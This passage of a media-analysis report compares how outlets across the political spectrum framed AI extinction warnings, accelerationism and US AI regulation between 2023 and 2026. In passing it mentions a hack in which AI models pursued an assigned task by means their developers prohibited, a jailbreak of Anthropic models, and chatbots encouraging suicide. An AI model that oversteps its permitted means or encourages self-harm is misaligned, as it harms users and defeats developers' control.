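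Lovely's *Obsolete* extends the frame to catastrophe. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Lovely concludes that it is better understood as a machine that produces labour than as a new kind of brain, and that it would free the owners of capital from depending on workers. He sorts people in the AI debate into worriers, accelerationists and critics, then adds a fourth group, reformers, to which he belongs. Reformers blame both present harms and possible catastrophes on competitive pressure, concentrated power and a lack of accountability. In their view, a company whose chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide and a company that loses control of a superintelligence have made the same kind of mistake, under the same pressure to release first.

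A writer can use this frame without deciding whether extinction is possible. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* sets that question aside, says AI clearly poses many kinds of catastrophic risk, and asks why "ruthless private companies" should have such power over the human future. The magazine's editor, Nathan Robinson, had asked on X how AI could possibly kill literally everyone, and someone with his doubts can still accept the article's conclusion.

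The journalist Jonathan Cook also blames the rich. *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us* (Cook, 2026) claims in its headline that "dumb billionaires" are already doing the killing. The article's text is less dismissive of AI risk than the headline. Cook expects a superintelligence, if anyone manages to build one, would probably care about people no more than people care about ants or spiders.

Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, flatly rejects the idea that AI could cause human extinction but thinks it may help the movement against large technology companies. Truthdig's article predicts that apocalyptic talk will instead mislead the opposition. Both predictions are guesses about how the public will react.

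The corporate-power frame explains why companies might take reckless risks, but it is less helpful on the technical problem, because a publicly owned laboratory could also train an AI with the wrong aims and fail to notice. Breaking up the largest companies could even increase the number of developers racing each other. A government that acted on this frame would still need a way to test whether AI systems are safe.

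### Writers who accept the danger

Several left-wing and progressive outlets published articles in September 2026 that took the extinction claim largely at face value. *If AI Could End Humanity, Why Aren't We Acting Like It?* (Taylor, 2026), published in Britain's Byline Times, argued that nobody can dismiss the warnings as the ravings of technophobes when they come from people who built the systems, and asked why companies were treating AI as a race. Ball argued the opposite a day later, claiming that insiders are less reliable than other commentators.

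The Nation, one of the oldest progressive magazines in the United States, published two such articles that month. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) argued that the recent incidents were reason to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. In *How AI Could Kill Us All*, Klare (2026) described possible routes to human extinction, starting with the Hugging Face hack.

Klare describes superintelligent AI as "a mathematical construct with its own aspirations and preferences" that will owe humans no loyalty. He is as certain that AI will have aims of its own as Seymour is that it can't. The hack shows only that present models can pursue an assigned task by means their developers prohibited, not what a much more capable system would prefer.

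Two other articles from that September, neither of which dismisses the danger, show how differently people on the left can react to it. Dan La Botz, in International Viewpoint's *Battle over AI Creates New Political Allies and Enemies* (2026), relies on the insiders. He quotes Coxon at length without disputing him and compares the argument to the one over nuclear energy in the 1950s. He lists Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei alongside Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren and Steve Bannon as people who want to slow or regulate AI. This is surprisingly generous for a socialist magazine, since the first three ran companies that were developing the technology at the time. Seymour would probably say that La Botz had taken the companies' advertising at face value.

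Josh Marshall is more wary in *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, a post on Talking Points Memo, the liberal news site he founded. He reports a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of extinction from AI, but cautions that majority opinion may be a poor guide to reality on this issue. He is impressed by the depth of public hostility to AI, which he considers distinct from opposition to data centres.

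La Botz and Marshall also seem to disagree about the public. La Botz sees "no mass public response" and ends, "We have a new movement to build." Marshall sees an almost unfathomable amount of fear and hatred. Both could be right, since La Botz is looking for organized action and Marshall is looking at poll answers.

### Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that AI smarter than humans at everything will end life on Earth if companies succeed in building it. Because the book appeared a year before Coxon's resignation, its reviews give some idea of how liberal outlets treated the claim in a quieter period.

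The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (22 September 2025) notes that many predictions of catastrophe have failed, from Malthus's on population to the Y2K computer bug, and that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. Conservative writers who complain about "doomerism" use similar lists to dismiss the danger, but the Guardian's reviewer says that a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right", and advises readers to watch for their own motivated reasoning.

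The New York Times was less receptive. In its Book Review, Stephen Marche reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book alongside *The AI Con* and a third book, under the headline "A.I. Bots or Us: Who Will End Humanity First?" (quoted in Simanaitis, *A.I. Primers*, 2025). Grouping the books this way presented the risk of extinction as one side of a dispute in which the other side called it a fraud. Marche was scathing about Yudkowsky and Soares.

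The science writer Adam Becker reviewed the book for The Atlantic under the title *The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying*, which applies the hype frame to people who want the industry shut down. Doctorow also treats the book as a prime example of doom that flatters the product. In Vox, Sigal Samuel called the belief that AI will kill everyone a worldview rather than an argument, and compared it with the rival view that AI is a normal technology.

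Other reviewers focused on whether the book was correct. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, in the liberal magazine The Argument, called this the only question that matters for a book with such a claim. *If Anybody Builds It, Everybody Dies*, from the British socialist group Workers Power, placed "AI doomers" among the technology's sceptics, alongside people worried about layoffs, surveillance and environmental damage. A socialist who sees them that way is more likely to consider an alliance with them than one who has read Becker or Doctorow.

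Reservations about the book were not limited to the left. Kraus (2025) reviewed it for Lawfare, a site about law and national security, and summed up his verdict in the title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* found the book's projections terrifying but not all equally convincing. A cool review in a liberal newspaper is therefore poor evidence of a liberal frame, because the reviewer may have found the argument overconfident, as many people who worry about AI did.

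### Whether the left has moved towards acceptance

Coverage has shown some signs of a shift since 2023. In Jacobin's January 2024 cover story, Lovely observed that socialists who wrote about AI usually raised discrimination or automation. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* later argued that the left had largely refused to engage seriously with AI, and quoted Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who thought it had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future. By September 2026 Jacobin and The Nation were both publishing writers who told the left to take the danger seriously.

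The Atlantic offers a closer comparison, because Wong, who had called doomerism a decoy in 2023, returned to the subject in August 2025. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), he wrote that the doomers' underlying concerns had "become harder to dismiss", citing chatbots that seemed to be driving people into psychotic episodes and giving instructions for self-mutilation. These present harms had made him more sympathetic to people who fear extinction but had not convinced him that extinction was any closer. The magazine published Becker's review a month later.

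The September 2026 articles are similarly divided.

| View of the extinction warnings | Articles from September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hype or fantasy | Merchant (12th), Ball in The New World (14th), Seymour in Jacobin (16th), Truthdig (22nd) |
| Less urgent than other harms, or left open | Lennard (14th), Cook (16th), Marshall in Talking Points Memo (16th), Marcetic in Jacobin (24th) |
| A danger to take seriously | Taylor (13th), Futrelle (14th), Phillips (17th), La Botz in International Viewpoint (25th), Klare (30th) |

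These are prominent examples, so the totals are weak evidence of how common each view was. Nearly all are opinion articles, and editors often commission those to present opposing views. Jacobin published one article for each row within nine days.

The claim that liberal and left-wing outlets came around to accepting catastrophic AI risk also assumes that they dismissed it at first, which is unclear. Vox published Kelsey Piper's *The Case for Taking AI Seriously as a Threat to Humanity* in December 2018, years before ChatGPT, and Jacobin's cover story appeared only months after the 2023 statement on extinction. There is good evidence that acceptance had become a respectable position on the left by September 2026, but poor evidence that it had become the usual one. To find out, researchers would have to code random samples from the same outlets in 2023, 2025 and 2026 as accepting the danger,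 dismissing it or leaving it open.

Even a clear rise might not last. The accepting articles rely heavily on the hacking incidents and Coxon's resignation, which dominated AI news for weeks. Writers who changed their minds because of those events could change them again if a year passed without similar events.

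## How outlets cover accelerationism and AI regulation

Most coverage of AI regulation has been about innovation, competition with China, the power of technology companies and the president's motives. Catastrophic risk was central to coverage of California's SB 1047 but marginal in the other big American disputes. Conservative and liberal outlets used many of the same arguments, and party loyalty only partly explains which ones they chose.

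### How accelerationism became news

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as an online movement of people who wanted technology to advance as fast as possible. According to the Wikipedia article *Effective accelerationism*, the movement's founders, Guillaume Verdon and a pseudonymous writer called Bayeslord, hoped to "usher in the next evolution of consciousness". Followers called their opponents "doomers" or "decels" (short for deceleration). In 2023 the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan added "e/acc" to their social media profiles.

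On 16 October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He argued that AI would save lives, so anyone who slowed it down would share the blame for preventable deaths. He also listed ideas he considered hostile, including existential risk, sustainability and tech ethics. The Ankler, a newsletter about Hollywood, credited the manifesto with bringing an esoteric idea into the mainstream.

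The business press was not especially friendly to Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto." Fortune published two articles about it the next day. Meyer (2023) argued that it was both political and utopian, despite Andreessen's denials. Roberts (2023) called Andreessen an "expert provocateur and media manipulator" and found the style more notable than the substance. Other business writers treated e/acc as a fashion. Smith (2023), in *Can Marc Andreessen's e/acc techno-optimist vision work in fusty old Europe?*, described it as the new profile badge for founders who had once used cartoon apes as their profile pictures.

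Critics of the technology industry took the manifesto's politics more seriously. 404 Media's headline, *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"*, led with his most extreme claim, though Andreessen had written about slowing AI by any means, not only regulation. *Effective obfuscation*, an article in the newsletter Citation Needed, compared e/acc with effective altruism, a movement whose members often treat AI as a threat to human survival. It noted that effective altruists were also pushing to build advanced AI, only more slowly.

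A month after the manifesto, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Fortune (2023) described a Silicon Valley split between accelerationists and doomers, with Andreessen in effect saying "I told you so". The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with its members, a complaint more about honesty than about the speed of AI development. Presenting the crisis as a fight between two movements made it easier to follow, but also made e/acc seem more important to it than the evidence showed.

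Andreessen later supported Donald Trump, but the right as a whole did not embrace accelerationism. The populist magazine Compact, for example, published an attack on it. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* mocked accelerationists for a political bet that had gone wrong. Left-leaning critics and populist conservatives thus both criticized accelerationism, while the business press mostly covered e/acc as a Silicon Valley curiosity.

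### Biden's executive order and its repeal

Joe Biden's order of 30 October 2023 required developers of the most powerful AI models to give the government their safety test results, and told agencies to write standards for AI. The White House also promised benefits for privacy, civil rights, workers and American leadership, so reporters could choose from several angles. One article, which AllSides placed on the left, led with harm to workers (AllSides, *Biden's Sweeping AI Executive Order Calls for Standards to 'Mitigate Harms'*, 2023).

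Carroll (2025), in *Media Bias Alert*, collected several headlines to compare Fox and CNN. One from Fox News reported a warning from state attorneys general that the order could centralize control of technology and serve "political ends". CNN's report described a plan to regulate AI's risks "while also harnessing its potential", which Carroll considers close to the administration's own language.

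Trump promised during his campaign to replace an order he called "dangerous", saying, in words quoted by Brookings, that it "hinders AI innovation and imposes radical left-wing ideas". He revoked it in January 2025. In July he returned to the complaint about ideology and signed an order that banned federal agencies from buying chatbots with a partisan bias. Brookings observed that the July order put a new and largely undefined burden on developers, although Trump's approach was otherwise anti-regulation.

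When Trump signed the order, he said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". Michigan Public (2025) reported that the order described diversity, equity and inclusion, among other things, as "an existential threat to reliable AI". A news search for "existential threat" would return that report, although it has nothing to do with extinction.

### SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers of very powerful models to test them for safety and made them liable for major harm. News coverage of the bill addressed catastrophe more directly than coverage of the other disputes. A public radio headline, KQED's *California Blinks*, described the bill as "Aimed at Catastrophic Harms", and WFDD's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley* mentioned a "kill switch" for systems that "went rogue".

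Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator who wrote the bill, argued that it would protect the public. After Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024, Wiener complained that the industry was still policing itself through unenforceable promises. MPR News (2024) listed groups that had lobbied against the bill, including OpenAI, Andreessen's investment firm and trade groups representing Google and Meta. They said it would slow AI development and hurt young companies.

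Democrats were on both sides, so outlets could not easily frame the story as left against right. AllSides (2024) carried a Lean Left outlet's report that the bill had divided the industry and drawn criticism from prominent Democrats. Fortune (2024) reported that more than a hundred Hollywood stars supported it but some of California's members of Congress did not.

Newsom's defenders also adapted an argument common among critics of the AI industry, that hypothetical risks distract from more practical safety work. Improve the News' *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) presents two opposing accounts of the veto. In one, his supporters complain that the bill "focused on hypothetical risks rather than practical, targeted safety solutions". Critics usually make this argument while calling for stricter rules on existing products, but here it supported a veto that the largest companies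 wanted.

### Preemption of state laws

One of OpenAI's arguments against SB 1047 was that AI needed one federal rule rather than a patchwork of state ones. In 2025 Republicans used this argument against state regulation in general. Republican leaders in Congress put a provision in Trump's tax bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. A later version cut the ban to five years and applied it only to states that wanted a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure and broadband.

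On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrat Maria Cantwell proposed the successful amendment. Blackburn had briefly agreed to the weaker version, then withdrew her support because it could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (quoted in FGS Global, 2025).

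Supporters and news outlets framed the Senate's 99-1 vote against a 10-year ban on AI safety laws in ways that appealed to different groups, without relying on the idea that AI might cause human extinction. Common Sense Media's *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* (2025) welcomed the vote as a victory "for kids, for families, and for our future". In The Markup (2025), Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, celebrated it with "This is how you take on big tech!" Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described it as a defeat for Silicon Valley and White House officials.

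Trump tried again in December 2025, signing an executive order that directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they found too restrictive. Coverage divided more clearly this time. AllSides' *Trump Signs Order to Curb State-Level AI Regulations* (2025) compared several reports. In their headlines, The Washington Post described Trump as defying "GOP critics" and "threatening states", while The Daily Wire described him as pushing back on "excessive" rules and blocking "state overreach". The Hill, which AllSides rates Center, used the plainer "fight state AI laws".

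The Post presented Trump's order as splitting his party, while The Daily Wire presented it as protecting an industry from interference. Both could support their framing with facts. Some Republicans opposed the order, and Trump justified it by citing competition with China, whose government he called unified because "they have one vote and that's President Xi".

The usual roles in American arguments about federal power had also partly reversed. StateScoop, which covers state government technology, reported that lawmakers and civil rights groups called the order a threat to states' rights and a gift to large technology companies. Some conservatives made the same complaint. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, later called preemption without a sensible federal law "just an amnesty for Big Tech".

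### Federal testing and the Anthropic export controls

In an executive order on 2 June 2026, the Trump administration asked companies to let the government test their most capable models before release. Bond and Shivaram (2026) explained in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* that agencies would develop tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and share information about the weaknesses they found.

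Officials had earlier compared the idea to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press reported that the final text expressly ruled out compulsory licences. Trump had postponed an earlier draft because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

Some of Trump's supporters thought his voluntary AI review order was too weak. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reported that more than 60 of them, including Steve Bannon, had signed a letter in May asking for what Bannon called "mandatory testing and government approval". Their position resembled the "Anti-Trump narrative" in Improve the News' *Trump Signs Voluntary AI Review Order*, which called a voluntary scheme a half-measure because companies could not be trusted to police themselves.

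Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Officials said another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a further reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had used Mythos.

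The news reports differed mainly in whose account came first. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* based its headline on an unnamed official's account. It also reported an allegation that Anthropic had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat, followed by a denial from a source close to the company. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) was more balanced, although the site advertises its "conservative reporting". It gave Anthropic's reply at length and noted that the company had let American and British government bodies test the models before launch.

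AllSides' *Anthropic Pulls Mythos 5 From Public After Government Restricts Use* (2026) shows similarly modest differences among three other outlets. CNBC quoted an Anthropic spokesperson who said the company had received no warning of a national security threat. The BBC presented the order as part of a series of disputes between Anthropic and the government. Just the News, rated Lean Right, stressed that the administration had until then mostly left AI alone in order to compete with China.

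Opinion writers were much harsher, and those on the right did not unite to defend the order. *Is the White House trying to hurt Anthropic?* (2026), in The Spectator Australia, called it "haphazard, incoherent, and possibly corrupt". *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, asked whether the order was retaliation. In The Free Press, the economist Tyler Cowen, who disclosed that he advised Anthropic, warned that such a move could cripple AI progress. A Washington Post editorial, *How not to defend against cyberthreats* (2026), said the government had chosen "the bluntest tool available" and had done nothing about the threat.

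Even people who wanted regulation could object to how the Trump administration went about it. FeedBagel's *Trump administration's forced shelving of Anthropic's AI model raises concerns* summarizes a Vox article whose writer thought blocking models without clear standards or due process would harm innovation and safety.

On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls. Fortune (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described two weeks of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. AI safety researchers normally use that word for the technical question of whether a system has the aims its developers intended, but Lutnick used it for national loyalty.

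### Which frames cross party lines

Nearly every main frame in these disputes had users on both sides of politics.

| Frame | On the right | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Trump, against Biden's order and state laws | Newsom, against SB 1047 |
| Race with China | The Daily Wire, for preemption | Critics of the Anthropic order |
| Regulatory capture | David Sacks, against compulsory licences | Closest equivalent: preemption as a gift to large companies |
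| States' rights | DeSantis, against preemption | State officials and civil rights groups, against the December order |
| Child safety | Blackburn, against the ten-year ban | Common Sense Media, against the ten-year ban |
| Public protection | Bannon and other Trump supporters, for compulsory testing | Wiener, for SB 1047 |

The race frame was the most flexible. It helped justify freeing AI companies from state laws, and suspicion of Chinese access then helped justify restricting one of them, Anthropic. Critics of the restriction also used the race frame. The Lowdown's *The White House War On Anthropic Exemplifies How the US Will Lose* (2026), a blog post that republished an Atlantic article by Matteo Wong, described the order as "petulant retribution" that would make America lose the race. A month later, a conservative article in the Washington Examiner, *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world'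 doomerism backfired on America* (2026), agreed that America's position had suffered but blamed Anthropic for begging the government to intervene.

Complaints about regulatory capture were more distinctive of the right. Fortune (2026) recalled that Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". After the export controls, the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* predicted that companies would want a predictable licensing system, which Anthropic had sought all along.

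According to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), the Financial Times tried to measure the talk behind this accusation and found that about 5 in every 1,000 words that Anthropic and Amodei published in 2026 related to risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. This confirms that Anthropic talked about danger more. It doesn't show that the talk caused the ban, or that it was insincere, since a company that sincerely feared its own products would also score high.

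### Data centres on Fox

The framing of AI as a race entered local politics through data centres, the buildings that house the computers for AI. Halting their construction would slow AI development even if supporters of a halt cared only about electricity bills. Media Matters, a liberal monitoring group, closely tracked coverage of data centres on Fox's two networks.

Media Matters' *Fox Business is framing local data center opposition as a threat* found that in 2025 Fox Business sometimes presented opposition to data centres as a response to real local concerns. In May the network interviewed a West Virginia mayor worried about water. In August it reported North Carolina residents' fears about land connected with the late racing driver Dale Earnhardt. In December the host Brian Brenberg said developers should not "suck up all the energy and suck up all the water" and defend it as capitalism.

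By late May 2026, some Fox hosts were questioning the loyalties of data-centre opponents. "You're against data centers, you are for China," said Larry Kudlow on 27 May, while admitting he had no evidence that the Chinese had infiltrated local groups. Fox also repeatedly gave airtime to Kevin O'Leary, an investor who claimed that China was funding opponents of his planned data centre in Utah. Fox later apologized on air, saying neither it nor O'Leary had evidence for the claim about the people and groups he had named.

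The clips show a shift, but Media Matters lists only seven examples of the older treatment and seven of the newer one, and it does not count all the segments Fox Business broadcast. The two treatments also overlap. On 19 May, Stuart Varney warned that opposition could "throttle" American AI, and two days later a Fox correspondent on the same programme reported Oregon residents' complaints about noise and electricity costs.

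There was a small amount of Chinese interference. OpenAI found accounts from China that posed as Americans and posted about data centres' energy use, but its head of threat investigations said in Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) that "the debate existed already" and that he saw no sign the campaign had succeeded. In August the social network X identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, but only about 200 of them, or 0.1 percent, had posted on AI and energy policy, which is weak support for the headline of Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026).

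Fox's own polling contradicted the idea that opposition to AI data centres was a left-wing cause. Berger's *Fox personalities blame "far-left activists" and China for driving data center opposition* cites a June 2026 Fox survey in which 78 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans opposed having one in their area. Republican legislators in several states had proposed temporary bans.

Other conservative broadcasters were divided over AI, and a few linked it to catastrophe. In clips collected for Media Matters' *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers*, Megyn Kelly worried that too few people were discussing AI's "existential threat" to human life. Glenn Beck also feared a very powerful AI, but he treated that fear as a reason to build faster. He asked listeners who disliked a local data centre how they would feel about their grandchildren living under "an all-powerful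 AI that comes from China". Matt Walsh, of The Daily Wire, asked what good winning the AI race would be if it impoverished millions of people and gave officials and companies new surveillance powers.

### Whether tone follows the party in power

Carroll, a public policy student at Pepperdine University, argues that CNN and Fox change their tone on AI rules depending on who is president. When Biden was president, Fox warned about control, but under Trump it reported that America "will win" the AI race. CNN presented Biden's executive order in the White House's terms but covered Trump's under the headline "Are AI models 'woke'? The answer isn't so simple." Carroll thinks such coverage hides how similar the two orders were, since both aimed to put limits on AI.

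He discusses only five articles, which he selected himself. One is a Fox report of critics calling a Biden order on "woke" AI a "social cancer". He dates it to February 2023, eight months before the order he says it describes. The orders were also less alike than he suggests. Biden's order covered safety tests and much else, while Trump's covered political bias in chatbots the government buys. An editor who disliked safety rules and "woke" chatbots would have preferred Trump's order regardless of which president signed it.

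The evidence on television news in general is much stronger. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied 408,464 episodes broadcast by six American networks between January 2013 and March 2025 in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026). They had GPT-4o score segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), trained a second program on its scores, and averaged the results for each episode. Human raters and four other language models gave similar results.

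| Network | Average score, 2013–2016 | Average score, 2017–2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSNBC | 46.1 | 34.3 | −11.8 |
| CNN | 50.2 | 42.0 | −8.2 |
| Fox News | 68.6 | 74.9 | +6.3 |

MSNBC and CNN moved left when Trump took office and back towards the centre after Biden won in 2020. CNN's slant therefore seems to depend on who is president, as Carroll's idea would predict. Fox, however, became more conservative after each election, whichever party won.

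But the scores measure slant, not approval of the government. If Fox called a Democrat's AI order a power grab and a Republican's identical order a triumph, both reports might score 80. So a steady conservative score doesn't show that Fox judges AI rules consistently. Dutta and colleagues also did not examine AI as a separate topic, and they found that slant varied considerably by topic, being strong on abortion and immigration and weaker on healthcare and crime.

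The June 2026 action against Anthropic is probably the most informative AI case for judging whether loyalty to Trump or dislike of regulation matters more in conservative coverage. On state AI laws, both led conservative outlets to the same position. They conflicted over Anthropic because a Republican president was restricting an American company. Fox Business put the administration's case first, which is consistent with loyalty to Trump, but the Washington Examiner, Reason and The Spectator Australia all published criticism of the order.

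Liberal writers faced the opposite conflict, because they wanted AI regulation but distrusted Trump. The Vox writer and the Post's editorial board both criticized the order. This fits the idea that tone depends on who holds power, but the way the government had acted gave them another reason to object.

Anthropic was also an unusually easy company for conservatives to dislike. The Washington Examiner called the government's action "rushed, opaque, and legally dubious" but directed much of its hostility at the company for requesting regulation. Restrictions on a company with better relations with the White House would be a clearer test of whether conservative outlets put their president or their opposition to regulation first.

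## The same extinction warnings in different outlets

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. News reports in left-wing and right-wing outlets described his warning in nearly the same words. Opinion writers disagreed much more, sometimes with reporters at their own outlet. British coverage of the 2023 warnings doesn't fit a simple left-right pattern either.

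### Why compare coverage of one event

Most of the content analyses described so far cover everything a group of outlets published about AI over months or years, so their results reflect both which stories the outlets ran and how they told them. Suppose a liberal newspaper runs ten stories about biased hiring software and a conservative newspaper runs ten about Chinese chips. Their coverage will differ in tone, topics and remedies even if both would have covered either subject the same way. When both newspapers report the same resignation, they can quote the same post and call the same people, so differences between their stories come mostly from framing.

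The comparison leaves out outlets that ignored the event, although ignoring an extinction warning is a significant editorial choice. Timing can also mislead, because a reporter who files on the first day can't quote an official who responds on the third. Local outlets often republish national stories. A report about Coxon on the website of KEYT, a local television station, came from CNN, so it isn't evidence of how KEYT's journalists see AI.

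### British newspapers in 2023

In March 2023 more than a thousand people from universities, politics and the technology industry signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training certain AI systems. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Unlike the letter, the statement proposed no specific remedy, so people who disagreed about remedies could all sign it. The signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

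Nine days after the statement, Brigitte Nerlich of the University of Nottingham searched the news database Nexis for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found over 2,000 English-language articles since 2005. About 200 were in British newspapers, the earliest from 2007 (Nerlich 2023, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*).

The count depends heavily on the search terms. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, used a much longer list of keywords and found 423 British articles from just the six months after ChatGPT's release. More than half were irrelevant, which left 196 articles from 33 newspapers. Most of those articles mentioned the danger only in passing.

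Nerlich also traced who was giving the warnings. For years British newspapers relied mainly on a few scientists and philosophers, such as the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Elon Musk appeared more often from 2015. Her sample first mentions OpenAI in December 2015, when the Financial Times described it as a nonprofit project that Musk and others had announced because they were worried about AI. By 2023 OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the main people newspapers quoted about the danger.

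Horváthová examined five of the 196 articles using critical discourse analysis, a method for studying whose interests a text's wording serves. A long feature in the Daily Mail, a right-wing tabloid, expressed the most alarm. It cited Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, warned about China, and complained that ChatGPT responded differently to requests for odes to Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Horváthová read its ending as a suggestion that people should abandon AI development altogether. American conservatives who complain about left-wing bias in chatbots usually want more competing models, but the Mail's writer combined that complaint with a case for stopping development.

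The most dismissive article, by Stephen Marche, appeared in the left-leaning Guardian. Marche called talk of extinction "silly" and "a distraction", compared it to religious belief, and argued that it worked as advertising for technology companies. Two years later he wrote the scathing New York Times review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The other three articles were less extreme. The Independent ran a short report on the May statement, consisting mainly of quotations from people in the industry. In The Times, two Oxford professors proposed six ways to contain AI but warned against over-regulation. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, mentioned the prime minister's meeting with AI company heads about an "existential threat", then discussed disinformation and opportunities for Scotland's life sciences industry.

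So the strongest demand for restraint came from the right and the strongest dismissal from the left. The studies of tone from 2019 to 2021 might suggest the reverse, but this pattern is consistent with Roe and Perkins, who found almost no partisan gap in British headlines from the same months.

The five articles relied heavily on Altman, Musk and Geoffrey Hinton, and treated academics and company heads as a single group of "experts". All the sources were men from rich Western countries. The writers seldom explained how AI might cause extinction. They usually quoted someone prominent on the danger and then changed the subject. Only Marche questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings.

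Horváthová chose the five articles for their variety, so they can't show how common any of this was. Even if she had drawn them at random, one sceptical article in five could mean a true share anywhere from under 1 percent to about 72 percent. She also says that she is left-wing and that she began the project because she had noticed newspapers dwelling on distant apocalypses.

She says the articles named people and institutions linked to effective altruism without mentioning the movement. Her examples include the Future of Life Institute, which she wrongly says Bostrom founded. The physicist Max Tegmark and several others founded it. The mistake doesn't affect her findings about whom the newspapers quoted.

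### How reporters described Coxon's warning

Coxon posted his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. By the next morning the post had 86 million views, according to Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*, a news report in the conservative Daily Wire. A day later it had over 150 million. Two current Anthropic employees quickly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees at AI developers tended to be more worried.

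The Daily Wire put a sentence from Coxon's post under its headline: "No other human activity poses this level of danger." The left-wing British outlet Novara Media put the same sentence under the headline of its report, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026). Someone who read only the top of each report would learn much the same thing from both. Novara's "warns" sounds more trusting than The Daily Wire's "claims", but Fortune also used "claims" and the conservative Washington Times used "warned".

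Some changes in wording affected the meaning more. Coxon wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out, which is a claim about his colleagues' views that a survey of AI companies' staff could check. The headline on Fortune's commentary by Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, presented it as his own prediction. Novara's headline gave the deadline as "within a decade", which was the period Hubinger used and could extend to 2036.

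Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", but The Washington Times (2026) reported him as saying that the technology was doing so. In Entman's terms, this changes the cause of the problem, which makes a law aimed at companies seem less obviously relevant. The change was probably a careless paraphrase rather than a political choice, since the rest of the report's opening quotes him faithfully.

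Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* led with Hubinger, the more senior of the two researchers. It gave both a lot of space without casting doubt on either, and a safety campaigner could have circulated it with few changes. It included Hubinger's qualification that present models pose little risk and that he feared superintelligence produced by AI improving itself. It also reported Coxon's explanation that Anthropic carries on because its staff think less responsible companies would otherwise get there first.

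CBS News drew more on science fiction. The summary line of its *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* quoted Coxon comparing AI's development to *The Terminator*. Its video *Anthropic researcher raises alarm after quitting job* presented his resignation as an accusation that both companies were behaving unethically. On 13 September the network broadcast an interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said, "We need to slow down" (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

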